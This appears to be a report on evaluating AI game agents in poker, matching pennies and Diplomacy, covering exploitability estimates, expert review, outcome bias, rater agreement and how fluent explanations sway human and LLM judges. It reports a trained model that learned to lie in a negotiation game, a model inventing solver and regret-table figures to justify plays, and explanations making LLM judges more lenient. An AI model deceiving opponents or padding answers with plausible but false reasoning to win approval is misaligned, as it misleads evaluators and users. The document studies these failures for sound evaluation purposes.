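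The estimate also depends on the wording of the question. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options. One player does better if the choices match and the other if they differ. In the symmetric version, each player should choose each option half the time. When the models could reason first and were trying to match, all six chose whichever option came first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Foster listed each option first equally often, so the totals came out close to 50–50. Those totals look like nearly perfect mixing, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

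A model's strategy can change with the language of the prompt. In *Skill Issue*, Gemma's play in Kuhn poker varied between languages mainly when it held the queen, while the play of the Qwen and Ministral models varied more. A best response computed against a model prompted in Malay might therefore win less against the same model prompted in Hebrew.

Models can also become predictable when they see their earlier choices. In another task, Foster told the models to choose between two options with equal probability and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six switched options 80% to 99% of the time, so they chose each option about equally often, but their next choice was easy to guess. Gemma 4 made exactly five choices of each kind in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so anyone who counted the first nine could have predicted the tenth with certainty.

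A model that remembers earlier hands may adjust to its opponent, so a counter-strategy based on those hands can stop working. An evaluator can erase the model's memory between hands to measure a fixed strategy, but the result is weak evidence of how exploitable the model is when it remembers.

### Estimating a model's strategy in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has only twelve information sets, so an evaluator can sample a model's whole strategy. The model holds one of three cards and faces one of four decisions: making the first move, responding to a bet after checking, or, when it acts second, responding to a check or to a bet.

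The evaluator first fixes the model version, settings, tools and prompt. She then asks the model about each information set 100 times, in a new conversation each time, for 1,200 replies in total. She includes situations that a sensible opponent would seldom create, because an exploiter might create them on purpose. She can skip a situation only if the model's own earlier choices rule it out. For example, if the model never checks the king, she does not need to ask how it would respond to a bet after that check.

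She uses half the replies to estimate the model's strategy and sets the rest aside. With 50 replies per information set, an estimated frequency near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Suppose the estimate for the first seat matches Anna's strategy from the start of this section. Ben's best response is then the one in the table, and the estimated exploitability is 1/9, or 0.111 chips per hand.

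This estimate tends to be too high, because the response exploits chance errors in the sample as well as real weaknesses. Suppose Ben plays the equilibrium perfectly and calls a bet with the queen one time in three. An evaluator asks him about this decision 20 times and sees five calls. He seems to fold too often, so Anna appears to gain 1/8 of a chip whenever she bets a jack instead of checking it. If the evaluator sees eight calls, Anna appears to gain 1/30 of a chip whenever she bets a king instead of checking it. Since 20 is not divisible by three, no sample of this size can match Ben's true calling rate, so he will always look exploitable, even if the estimates for all his other decisions are exact.

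To remove this bias, the evaluator keeps the response fixed and scores it against the replies she set aside. If the model calls with the queen 60% of the time in those replies instead of 50%, and otherwise plays the same, Ben's bluffs with the jack earn less and his bets with the king earn more. He wins 0.150 chips per hand instead of 0.167, which lowers the estimated exploitability to 0.150 − 0.056 = 0.094. The calculation averages over every deal, so card luck doesn't affect it. The evaluator should repeat it for the other seat and then let the response play some complete hands, because a model may act differently in the middle of a hand than when she asks about a single decision.

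If the response still beats the value of the game by more than the margin of error, the evaluator has found a real weakness. If not, the model may be hard to exploit, or the evaluator may have asked it too few questions.

Li and Huang estimate an opponent's strategy from limited data more cautiously. Their agent assumes that the opponent plays the equilibrium frequency unless the confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from it. In that case, the agent assumes the smallest departure from equilibrium that the interval allows. The agent is therefore less likely to act on noise, but it can miss the opponent's small errors. In short matches of a larger version of Leduc, it often had too little data to confirm any errors.

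### Measurements of language models

Foster measured how much an opponent could gain by predicting each model's choices in matching pennies. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's action and the other half to score it. Although the models could request random numbers to help them randomize their choices, the opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

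Much of the difference came from how the models used the random numbers. Haiku requested one for nearly every decision. In the asymmetric versions of the game, where one outcome has a larger prize, Gemma 4 requested one only 7% of the time, while Nemotron requested one 94% of the time but often used the wrong probabilities.

Without random numbers, the models were much more predictable. In the version with the largest prize, the player trying to match should still choose each option half the time, but the six models chose the large-prize option 95% to 99.7% of the time. An opponent who always made the other choice would earn 30% to 33% more than at equilibrium, calculated from Foster's figures. In the asymmetric versions, the players' earnings do not add up to a fixed total, so the model does not necessarily lose what the opponent gains.

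The models often computed the right strategy but did not play it. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave reasons for choosing a single option. When Foster told the models to choose between two options with unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini picked the more probable one every time. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measures the exploitability of strategies that models write out as lists of probabilities. This tests whether a model can find a good strategy, but a model with a perfect score could still be easy to exploit when it has to act.

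Opponents can find patterns in an agent's play without seeing its move probabilities. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) matched a language model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs. The programs had access to every earlier move, but the model did not. The model's attempts to vary its throws still left biases that the programs could exploit. It did better against them with a prompting method designed to make its choices properly random.

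A learned exploiter can also beat a language model in a game with conversation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters trained against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a negotiation game. After about 50 training steps, it began to win more than its opponent, sometimes by lying about which of them had the stronger hand. Against another agent, trained to reciprocate both cooperation and hostility, the same kind of learner learned to cooperate. The best response to an agent in such a game can benefit both players, so an evaluator has to check what the agent loses as well as what the exploiter gains.

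## Review by human experts

An exploiter's winnings show that an agent has a weakness, but someone still has to read the hands to find out what it is. EV losses have the same limitation. A solver can calculate that a bad call loses 3 big blinds in expected value, but not why the agent called. An expert who reads ten such calls may notice that they all come from overestimating how often opponents are bluffing. An automated profile like the one in *Poker Arena* can identify some weaknesses, but only in the skills its designers chose in advance.

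Experts can also judge play that an equilibrium solution doesn't address. A solver can find the best play against someone who calls too much only if it is given that person's strategy, which an experienced player can often guess from a few dozen hands. Such knowledge can measurably improve play, as when the advice experts wrote for PokerSkill more than halved GPT-5.5's losses.

In games with conversation, no solver can calculate the value of a message. Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English, scored more than twice the human average in an online league, but evaluators can't tell from that score how much of its success came from its messages rather than its moves. People who played with Cicero for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) were therefore asked to mark the messages they thought were deceptive. These marks record suspicions, so an evaluator still has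 to compare each message with what its sender did next.

### A review of nine models at poker

Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who founded a language-model lab, analysed the hands from PokerBattle, the 2025 event that OpenAI's o3 won. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that the nine models played at four nine-seat tables with stacks of 100 big blinds, which the software topped up. The organisers recorded each model's reasoning for every decision, and Livschitz used this reasoning as well as the models' actions.

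She thought the best models played well before the flop. o3, Claude and Grok chose sensible opening sizes and re-raising ranges, much as regular online players do. The models played worse after the flop, where they concentrated on the hand they held, neglected the rest of their range and overlooked many of the hands an opponent could have. Some misstated their own cards, the shared cards or the size of a bet, then used the mistake to justify an aggressive play.

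The stronger models also tried to exploit their opponents, citing statistics such as how often each one entered a pot. Llama 4 entered more than 60% of pots and seldom folded, so the others tried to play against it alone. Livschitz found this kind of adjustment reasonable in principle, but thought the models often changed their play too much on too little evidence. The models rarely bluffed on purpose. Many apparent bluffs came from models that had misread their hands, yet these same models called bets because they expected their opponents to bluff.

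An evaluator could check much of this without relying on Livschitz's judgment:

| Finding | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Models misstated cards and bet sizes | Compare the reasoning with the hand record |
| Llama 4 entered too many pots | Count them |
| Models overreacted to small samples | Calculate the margin of error |
| Gemini overestimated o3's bluffs in one large pot | Calculate how many bluffs the call needed, then estimate how often o3 bluffs |
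| Models neglected the rest of their range | Ask about the same situation with many different hands |
| Models seldom bluffed deliberately | Count bets with weak hands, then read the reasons given |

The third check takes only arithmetic. If an opponent re-raises at 3 of the first 10 opportunities, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. That is too little evidence for a model to treat this opponent as a habitual re-raiser.

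Gemini had a pair of queens and o3 a pair of aces, in a pot with three raises before the flop. Gemini recognised that it was often behind but committed 500 big blinds. Whether this was a good decision depends on how often o3 would bluff, as a simplified version of the hand shows. Suppose o3 goes all-in on the river for the size of the pot, so that a call must win one time in three to break even. Suppose also that o3 would do this with any pair of aces or kings, and that no ace, king or queen is among the shared cards. There are six ways to hold each pair, so 12 hands beat the queens, and the call breaks even if o3 would also bluff with 6 hands. With 12 bluffs, the call wins half the time and gains half a pot on average, while with 2 bluffs it wins one time in seven and loses an average of 0.57 of a pot.

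The arithmetic is certain but depends on an uncertain number of bluffs. A solver could calculate the equilibrium number from both players' ranges once only two players remained in the hand. If Gemini was trying to exploit o3, the relevant number is how often o3 actually bluffed in that situation, which can't be determined from one pair of aces.

Livschitz could see the models' names, their reasoning and the results. Van der Hoeven describes the big hands, which are a poor sample for estimating how often a model goes wrong. Livschitz warned that 3,800 hands are too few for firm conclusions about who plays best, and o3's profit of 48 bb/100 is within the margin of error. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* nevertheless said that o3 won because it played the most consistent game.

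Later independent work supports some of her findings. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports factual errors, and Provost and colleagues saw the newer GPT-5.3 misread cards and neglect the wider range. Livschitz expected developers to fix the more obvious errors, but she described errors rather than measuring their rates, so her findings can't show how much newer models have improved. The missing bluffs may partly reflect the size of the game, since the stronger models in weyxie's small betting games came close to equilibrium, which they could hardly have done without bluffing sensibly.

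### Professional commentary on the Kaggle matches

The Kaggle matches had live commentary but no panel of judges. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, names the poker professionals Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree and the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura as broadcast partners.

A commentator can establish that a particular error happened. If a model bets because it misreads its hand as a flush, anyone can confirm the error from the record. Commentary can also suggest patterns to test on the much larger round robin.

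Expert commentary can't provide an error rate, because commentators talk about whatever catches their attention and nobody counts the sound decisions they pass over. Commentators also can't tell from one bluff whether a model bluffs too often. Poker broadcasts usually show every player's cards, which makes the hands easier to follow but harder to judge fairly. The Game Arena commentators were also there to entertain an audience, and they were partners of a company whose models were competing.

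### Three experts on four Diplomacy programs

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a more systematic review, using the version of Diplomacy in which players communicate only through their moves. Four programs had played against people in an anonymous tournament. Three Diplomacy experts then each received 28 games, seven per program, in which every program played each of the seven powers once. The researchers removed usernames and dates that could have identified the programs.

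The experts' opinions of each program's strength were:

| Program | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | "Not great" | "Very weak" | "Poor" |
| BRBot | Better than an average human | "Fairly weak" | "Middling" |
| Diplodocus-High | "Practical" and "boring" | "Strong" | "Generally strong" |
| Diplodocus-Low | "Exceptional" | "Very weak" | "Very strong" |

The experts agreed that DORA was poor but disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. Experts 1 and 3 named it the strongest of the four agents, while Expert 2 chose Diplodocus-High. Expert 2 thought Diplodocus-Low abandoned its position for questionable adventures. Expert 3 thought it made some moves that no human would be expected to make, and that these were stronger than human moves.

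Expert 2's judgment of "very weak" is hard to defend, because both Diplodocus programs had higher average scores in the tournament than any other participant who played more than two games. Expert 2 may have misjudged an unfamiliar style, or may have received seven of the program's worst games. No two experts saw the same games, so the design cannot separate differences between reviewers from differences between games. Giving all three experts some games in common would have solved this.

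The experts agreed more in their specific criticisms than in their overall verdicts. In Diplomacy, a player can order a unit to support another player's unit, which strengthens that unit's move or defence and signals friendship. All three experts complained that BRBot gave support that made no sense. Expert 1 added that even its sensible offers failed because it made them to everyone, so they didn't signal friendship to any particular player. Expert 3 noticed that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it. A developer could work on both problems, which a win rate would not have revealed.

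The experts could see the programs' results but not their identities. Expert 1 mentioned Diplodocus-Low's "great results" while praising its play, and said BRBot's results indicated a higher level than its play suggested. Expert 1 would presumably have rated BRBot lower without seeing its results.

Experts can also look for weaknesses by playing. For *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, each tried to beat tables of six identical programs. They played 35 games in total against each of three programs, and the results suggested that the newest, SearchBot, was the hardest to exploit. With each power, they played against SearchBot last, when practice should have helped them. This strengthens the result, although tiredness could have made them play worse.

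### How results influence judgment

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher because it turned out well. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated part of that experiment with 692 people. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation. Half the participants learned that it had succeeded and half that it had failed, and they rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

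| Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The difference was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large effects for a psychology experiment. The outcome seems to influence people's ratings even when they believe it should not count. The 44 participants who said it should not count still gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, though with so few people the size of that gap is uncertain.

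Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario and recruited ordinary people online, so their figures don't directly apply to poker professionals, who learn early that good plays can lose. But professionals in other fields show the same bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which basketball coaches changed their strategy more often after a loss, even a narrow, uninformative one. In another study they cite, peer reviewers were more likely to recommend a manuscript with positive results than an otherwise identical one without them. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* also found the bias outside medicine, in all four dilemmas presented to 46 participants.

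Outcomes can be legitimate evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a physician whose patients keep dying may be bad at estimating risk. But a poker reviewer who has the player's cards, the bets and the opponent's history learns nothing about the quality of a call from the next card. Seeing the opponent's hidden cards over many hands does help the reviewer learn how the opponent plays, which is useful for judging later decisions, but the player couldn't have used those cards in the hand under review.

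Seeing the opponent's cards produces hindsight errors, such as blaming Alfred for betting his pair of kings into Betty's straight. Reputation may also distort judgment, leading reviewers to look for hidden merit in a strange bet if they know a superhuman program made it, but to call the same bet a blunder if they know it came from a chatbot. Even when the player is anonymous, habit can mislead reviewers. Many players would criticise Anna for checking every king in Kuhn poker, although doing so is part of one of her equilibrium strategies.

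An evaluator can test reviewers for outcome bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a method in which people rate ten decisions, then rate the same decisions a week later with different outcomes. The difference between the two sets of ratings measures the bias. Poker suits this method because an evaluator can replace the river card and leave everything before it unchanged.

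### A review procedure

The purpose of the review determines which decisions the evaluator selects. To estimate how often an agent errs, she draws decisions at random from its play. To find its weaknesses, she can add decisions from large pots and unusual situations, as long as she excludes them when calculating the error rate. A random sample contains many easy decisions. Billings and Kan note that most of the choices facing one player, Alfred, were easy, so even playing a hand well was little evidence of his skill.

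She then prepares each decision as the player faced it, with the player's cards, the shared cards, the stacks and the bets so far. She removes the result, the opponent's cards, the player's name and any explanation, since a fluent explanation can also sway a reviewer. She tells the reviewers whether to assume an equilibrium opponent or the actual one, and if it's the actual one, she includes the earlier hands that the agent could have used. Billings and Kan point out that an average player might take Betty's play for wild gambling, but that it can't be judged properly without knowing how Alfred had been playing.

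Each reviewer works alone and rates every legal action before learning which one the agent chose. In no-limit hold'em, this means folding, calling and a few representative bet sizes. The reviewer estimates how many big blinds each action loses compared with the best one, and may rate several as equal. Rating the alternatives first makes it harder to invent a justification for the agent's choice afterwards. The reviewer also writes down the range they assumed for the opponent. If two experts disagree about calling with the queens, for example, their notes may show that one assumed 12 bluffs and the other 2. They can then discuss the number of bluffs, which is a narrower question than whether to call.

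The reviewers see the agent's choices only after recording these ratings. If the evaluator wants a diagnosis, the reviewers then also see the agent's reasoning and the rest of its hands. They can then identify the misunderstanding behind a set of errors, but they can't change the ratings.

Some of the decisions should have known answers. Suppose the evaluator mixes in 50 clear mistakes and 50 sound actions that a solver has already checked, and a reviewer flags 40 of the mistakes and 15 of the sound actions. The reviewer therefore catches 80% of mistakes but also condemns 30% of sound play. If the same reviewer flags 35% of the agent's decisions, and *x* is the agent's true error rate, then

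0.8*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.35

so *x* is 10%. Without the known answers, the evaluator would have reported an error rate more than three times too high. The correction assumes that the test decisions are about as hard to judge as the agent's own.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers can agree often just because most decisions are sound. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

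A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Two reviewers might each judge 100 actions from an ordinary sample, and then 100 from a sample with many more mistakes.

| | Ordinary sample | Sample with more mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 80 | 45 |
| Both say mistake | 5 | 40 |
| Only the first says mistake | 10 | 10 |
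| Only the second says mistake | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the ordinary sample, the first reviewer rates 85% of the actions as sound and the second rates 90% as sound. If they assigned ratings at random at these rates, they would agree on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of the actions. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. They agree just as often in the other sample, but kappa is higher there because much less agreement is expected by chance.

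*SPIN-Bench* (2025) shows why the correction for chance agreement matters. Its researchers labelled 5% of the negotiation messages in their Diplomacy games by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agreement on the six measures ranged from 91.67% to 100%. These figures may reflect accurate labelling, but if a feature appeared in only one message in 12, a labeller that never reported it would also score 91.67%.

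Kappa has the opposite weakness, because a few disagreements can make it low when one answer is very common, even if the reviewers are careful. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.81 for the ordinary sample above and 0.70 for the other. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table of answers along with whichever statistic they choose, and avoid comparing one study's AC1 with another's kappa.

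*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used AC1, a measure of agreement between raters, to compare labels for the tactics in 128 Diplomacy messages. Three experts, all authors of the study, had an average agreement of 0.678, described in the study as substantial. Language models agreed moderately with the experts on average, and crowd workers given the same instructions agreed with the experts much less. Recruiting more reviewers is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting skilled ones. The experts' score may overstate the method's reliability, because people who design a set of categories together are likely to apply them in the same way.

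Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, since players who learned from the same books can share the same errors. Where a solver exists, the evaluator should use it to settle disagreements and to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, with the reviewers' assumed ranges as inputs. If the solver's EVs for two actions differ by less than its likely error, neither reviewer was wrong. In games such as Diplomacy, where no solver can settle disagreements, the evaluator should report each opinion separately. Averaging the three verdicts on Diplodocus-Low, for example, would rate it a fairly good program, though none of the experts thought so.

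## How a fluent explanation can make a poor choice look justified

A poker player who makes a bad call can say that the opponent might have been bluffing, and nobody can refute this because it is true. In chess, critics can see the whole board, so they can usually refute a player's defence of a losing move by giving a sequence of moves.

Whether a call is good depends on how often the explanation's claim about the opponent's hand is true, because the call's expected value is an average over all the hands the opponent could hold, weighted by how likely each one is.

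Almost every action is the best one against some hand the opponent could hold. To defend an action, a writer only has to describe such a hand convincingly and leave out how likely the opponent is to hold it.

### Two explanations of one river bet

Suppose a language model holds the king of diamonds and the ten of clubs. The flop is the king of spades, nine of hearts and six of hearts, followed by the three of clubs and the two of diamonds. The opponent has bet on every round since the flop, and now bets 20 big blinds into a pot of 40. The model might call and write:

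> Two hearts came on the flop and no third one followed, so every flush draw has missed. A player with a missed draw can only win by bluffing. I have top pair and I'm getting three to one on my money. If I fold hands this strong, my opponent can bluff me every time.

Or it might fold and write:

> My opponent has bet three times in a row, which represents real strength. My ten is a weak kicker, so I lose to ace-king, king-queen and king-jack. I can't beat any hand that would bet here for value. Disciplined players fold one pair against this much aggression.

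Both paragraphs describe the cards correctly and sound like a poker coach, but neither includes an estimate of how often the call would win. A call risks 20 big blinds to win 60, so it has to win at least 25% of the time (20/80) to break even.

Now suppose the opponent would bet this way with ace-king, king-queen or king-jack, and with any two of the ace, queen, jack and ten of hearts. Two kings are unaccounted for, and each can go with four aces, four queens or four jacks, which makes 24 hands that beat the model. The model beats only the 6 missed flush draws, so the call wins 6 times in 30, or 20% of the time. Its EV is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4 big blinds, so the model should fold.

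If the opponent would also bluff with an eight and a seven of the same suit, a missed straight draw, then 10 of the opponent's 34 possible hands are bluffs. Calling then wins 29% of the time and gains 3.5 big blinds on average. The right choice therefore depends on whether this opponent bluffs with eight-seven, which is missing from both paragraphs. With exactly 8 bluffs, calling and folding would have the same expected value. Either action would be fine, but a paragraph claiming that one was clearly better would be wrong.

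Li and colleagues, who built PokerSkill, suspect that models that know poker theory play badly because they have trouble choosing which principle should govern a particular decision. They call this the decision-binding problem. For example, the strength of the hand and the betting may favor different actions. A model that picks the wrong principle can still explain that principle correctly.

### Three flaws in the models' reasoning

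In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues compared what models write with how they play. They matched eight language models against four conventional programs in limit hold'em and in Leduc hold'em, which uses a six-card deck. Three of the programs had learned by trial and error, and the fourth approximated equilibrium play. Each model played 50 deals twice against each program, swapping seats the second time. Every model lost to the equilibrium program in both games.

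Lin and colleagues blame three flaws. The models used rules of thumb instead of analysis, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning.

In one example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, held the two of clubs and the ten of hearts. It described the hand as a suited connector, meaning two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks, and raised. The hand is neither suited nor connected. Lin and colleagues also cite this as a case of a model raising despite knowing it should fold, but the reasoning they print concludes that it should raise.

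A hand played by GPT-4o better illustrates that last flaw. The model held the king of spades and the ten of clubs, and could call 1 chip into a pot of 3. An equity calculator gives this hand about a 60% chance of winning. GPT-4o described the hand as marginal and then as too weak to continue profitably, concluded that the optimal decision was to call, and answered "fold".

Lin and colleagues measured the flaws by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 explanations per model from 0 to 2 on three scales. It graded factual accuracy by comparing the reasoning with figures from an equity calculator.

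### Teaching a model to sound like a professional

Lin and colleagues then tried to fix the flaws by training Qwen2.5-7B. They collected about 5,000 decisions made by a solver. For each one, they gave GPT-5-mini the solver's action probabilities, both players' chances of winning and their likely hands, and asked it to explain the action in eight steps, as a professional would. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these explanations and actions. In a second stage, they rewarded it based on the solver's regret for each action.

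GPT-5-mini wrote each explanation after the solver had chosen the action, with access to the relevant figures. When Qwen2.5-7B plays, it has to write the same kind of explanation without them.

The table gives the judge's scores in Leduc hold'em and the average chips won or lost per 100 games against the four conventional programs.

| Model | Principled reasoning | Factual accuracy | Consistency with action | Chips |
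|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | −136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | −9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | +14 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, solver feedback only | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expert examples and self-play | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −112 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, expert examples and solver feedback | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −45 |

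Training the model on both expert examples and solver feedback raised its score for principled reasoning from 0.95 to 1.93, above o4-mini's 1.80. The expert examples seem to have changed the style of its explanations, since the version trained on solver feedback alone scored 0.94. The model trained on both reached only 1.06 for factual accuracy and still lost to all four conventional programs.

The version trained on both expert examples and self-play doubled its principled-reasoning score, but it lost more chips to each of the four programs than the untrained model did. During self-play, it learned from the results of games against copies of itself, with no feedback from the solver.

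In this table, factual accuracy is a much better guide to play than principled reasoning. Ranking the eight rows by factual accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by chips, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Ranking them by principled reasoning puts the two versions trained on expert examples first and second, although they finished fourth and seventh in chips. GPT-4.1-mini won the most chips but scored about half as much as o4-mini for principled reasoning.

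The higher score can conceal errors in the trained model's explanations, as one example from Leduc shows. In Leduc, each player has one private card, and a single shared card is dealt before the second betting round. The model held a queen, the shared card was a king, and it could fold, check or raise. In seven numbered points, it wrote that the equilibrium strategy was to call with probability 1.0 and that the regret tables favoured only calling. Calling was not a legal action, and the model had no solver or regret tables to consult. It also said its queen might improve to a pair, although no more cards would be dealt.

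The training may have favoured this style by design, because Lin and colleagues discarded training examples that scored poorly on the same three scales they later used to test the model. They also validated the judge on 20 professional-style explanations written with GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. This shows that the judge recognises the style, but not that it would mark down a skilful imitation with a wrong conclusion.

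The samples are small. If a player typically wins or loses 4 chips in a game of Leduc, each figure in the chips column has a standard error of about 20. In that case, chance could explain both the self-play version's decline and the solver-feedback version's improvement. The gain in principled reasoning is much larger relative to its noise, at about 20 points out of 40 over the 20 explanations, but the trained model's lead over o4-mini is less than 3 points. The models are also old by late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how well current models play or explain themselves.

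### When a solver supplies the action

Lin and colleagues had more success with ToolPoker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained to consult a solver. One query returns the equilibrium action, the chance of winning and the likely hands. The model then writes an explanation and gives its answer. In training, it gained a point for giving the solver's action and lost one for giving any other.

ToolPoker won an average of 7 chips per 100 games against the conventional programs in Leduc, losing narrowly only to the equilibrium program. Its explanations scored 1.96 for principled reasoning and 1.95 for factual accuracy. These are good results for the whole system, but the solver chose the actions, so a clear explanation of a play doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B could have found it on its own.

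Lin and colleagues also trained ToolPoker without the reward for giving the solver's action. This version lost an average of 62 chips per 100 games to three of the conventional programs, close to the untrained model's 66, but still scored 1.89 for principled reasoning. They report a similar pattern when the solver is only sometimes available. Factual accuracy falls first, while the other two scores stay relatively high, so a reader would struggle to tell from the style that the figures were no longer real.

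Even with a solver, ToolPoker made mistakes. It sometimes described the situation wrongly to the solver, and sometimes received the right action but gave a different one. Both problems appear in the sample of training data that Lin and colleagues print. In the reasoning, each player has put in 10 chips, but the query gives the amount as 6. The final answer is to call, which is not among the legal actions listed in the query (raising, folding and checking).

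### Good reasoning about the wrong cards

An explanation can also follow sensibly from a situation that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held the four of hearts and the seven of spades. Two of the shared cards were fours, which gave it three of a kind on the turn. A second three on the river made that a full house. It wrote, "I have QKo on a 5d4c3h4s board—complete air with no pair." The model had mistaken its cards for a king and a queen of different suits ("QKo") and called the hand worthless ("air").

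A player who really held a king and a queen there would be right to call them worthless, so a reviewer who saw only the explanation would have no reason to object. Anyone with the hand record could spot the mistake in seconds.

Smaller misreadings are harder to notice, especially next to a correct calculation. In one hand that Provost and colleagues print, GPT-5.3 held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades and faced a raise to 2.25 big blinds. It correctly wrote that it needed about 28% equity to call, since the call cost 1.25 big blinds and would make the pot 4.5. But it mistakenly described the hand as suited and cited its "strong playability", which in a suited hand comes partly from the chance of making a flush.

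### Effects on human readers

Experiments on other tasks suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept an AI's answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right three-quarters of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

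Participants' accuracy improved because they followed the AI's advice more often, and that advice was usually right. Always following it would have improved their accuracy further, since the AI was right 75% of the time and the four groups' accuracy ranged from 62% to 67%.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. This made people accept more correct advice, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The extra verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other, even though the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. A poker explanation in which position, pot odds and the opponent's habits all favour a call might persuade people in the same way, since one model wrote all three points to support the same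 action.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which the effect of explanations varied by task. In the first, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation, in words or as a heat map, left accuracy nearly unchanged at 48.8% but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

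In the second experiment, which also used visual puzzles, people who saw written explanations found the right answer after a wrong AI prediction 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. Each group had 20 people, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

The third experiment, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, had the opposite result. People corrected 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 47.5% when they also saw a written explanation. They also agreed with more of its correct answers, so their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

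Cohen and colleagues conclude that the right kind of support depends on the task. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. With a poker explanation, a reader can check the cards and the pot odds against the record but has to estimate the opponent's range, and the choice between calling and folding often depends on that estimate.

### Effects on language-model judges

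Fluent explanations can also mislead language models that grade other models' answers, known as LLM judges. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 of them on questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

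| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges rejected fewer right answers and fewer wrong answers, by similar amounts. They had become more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem. A model that explains its answers could then outscore one that gives the same answers without explanations.

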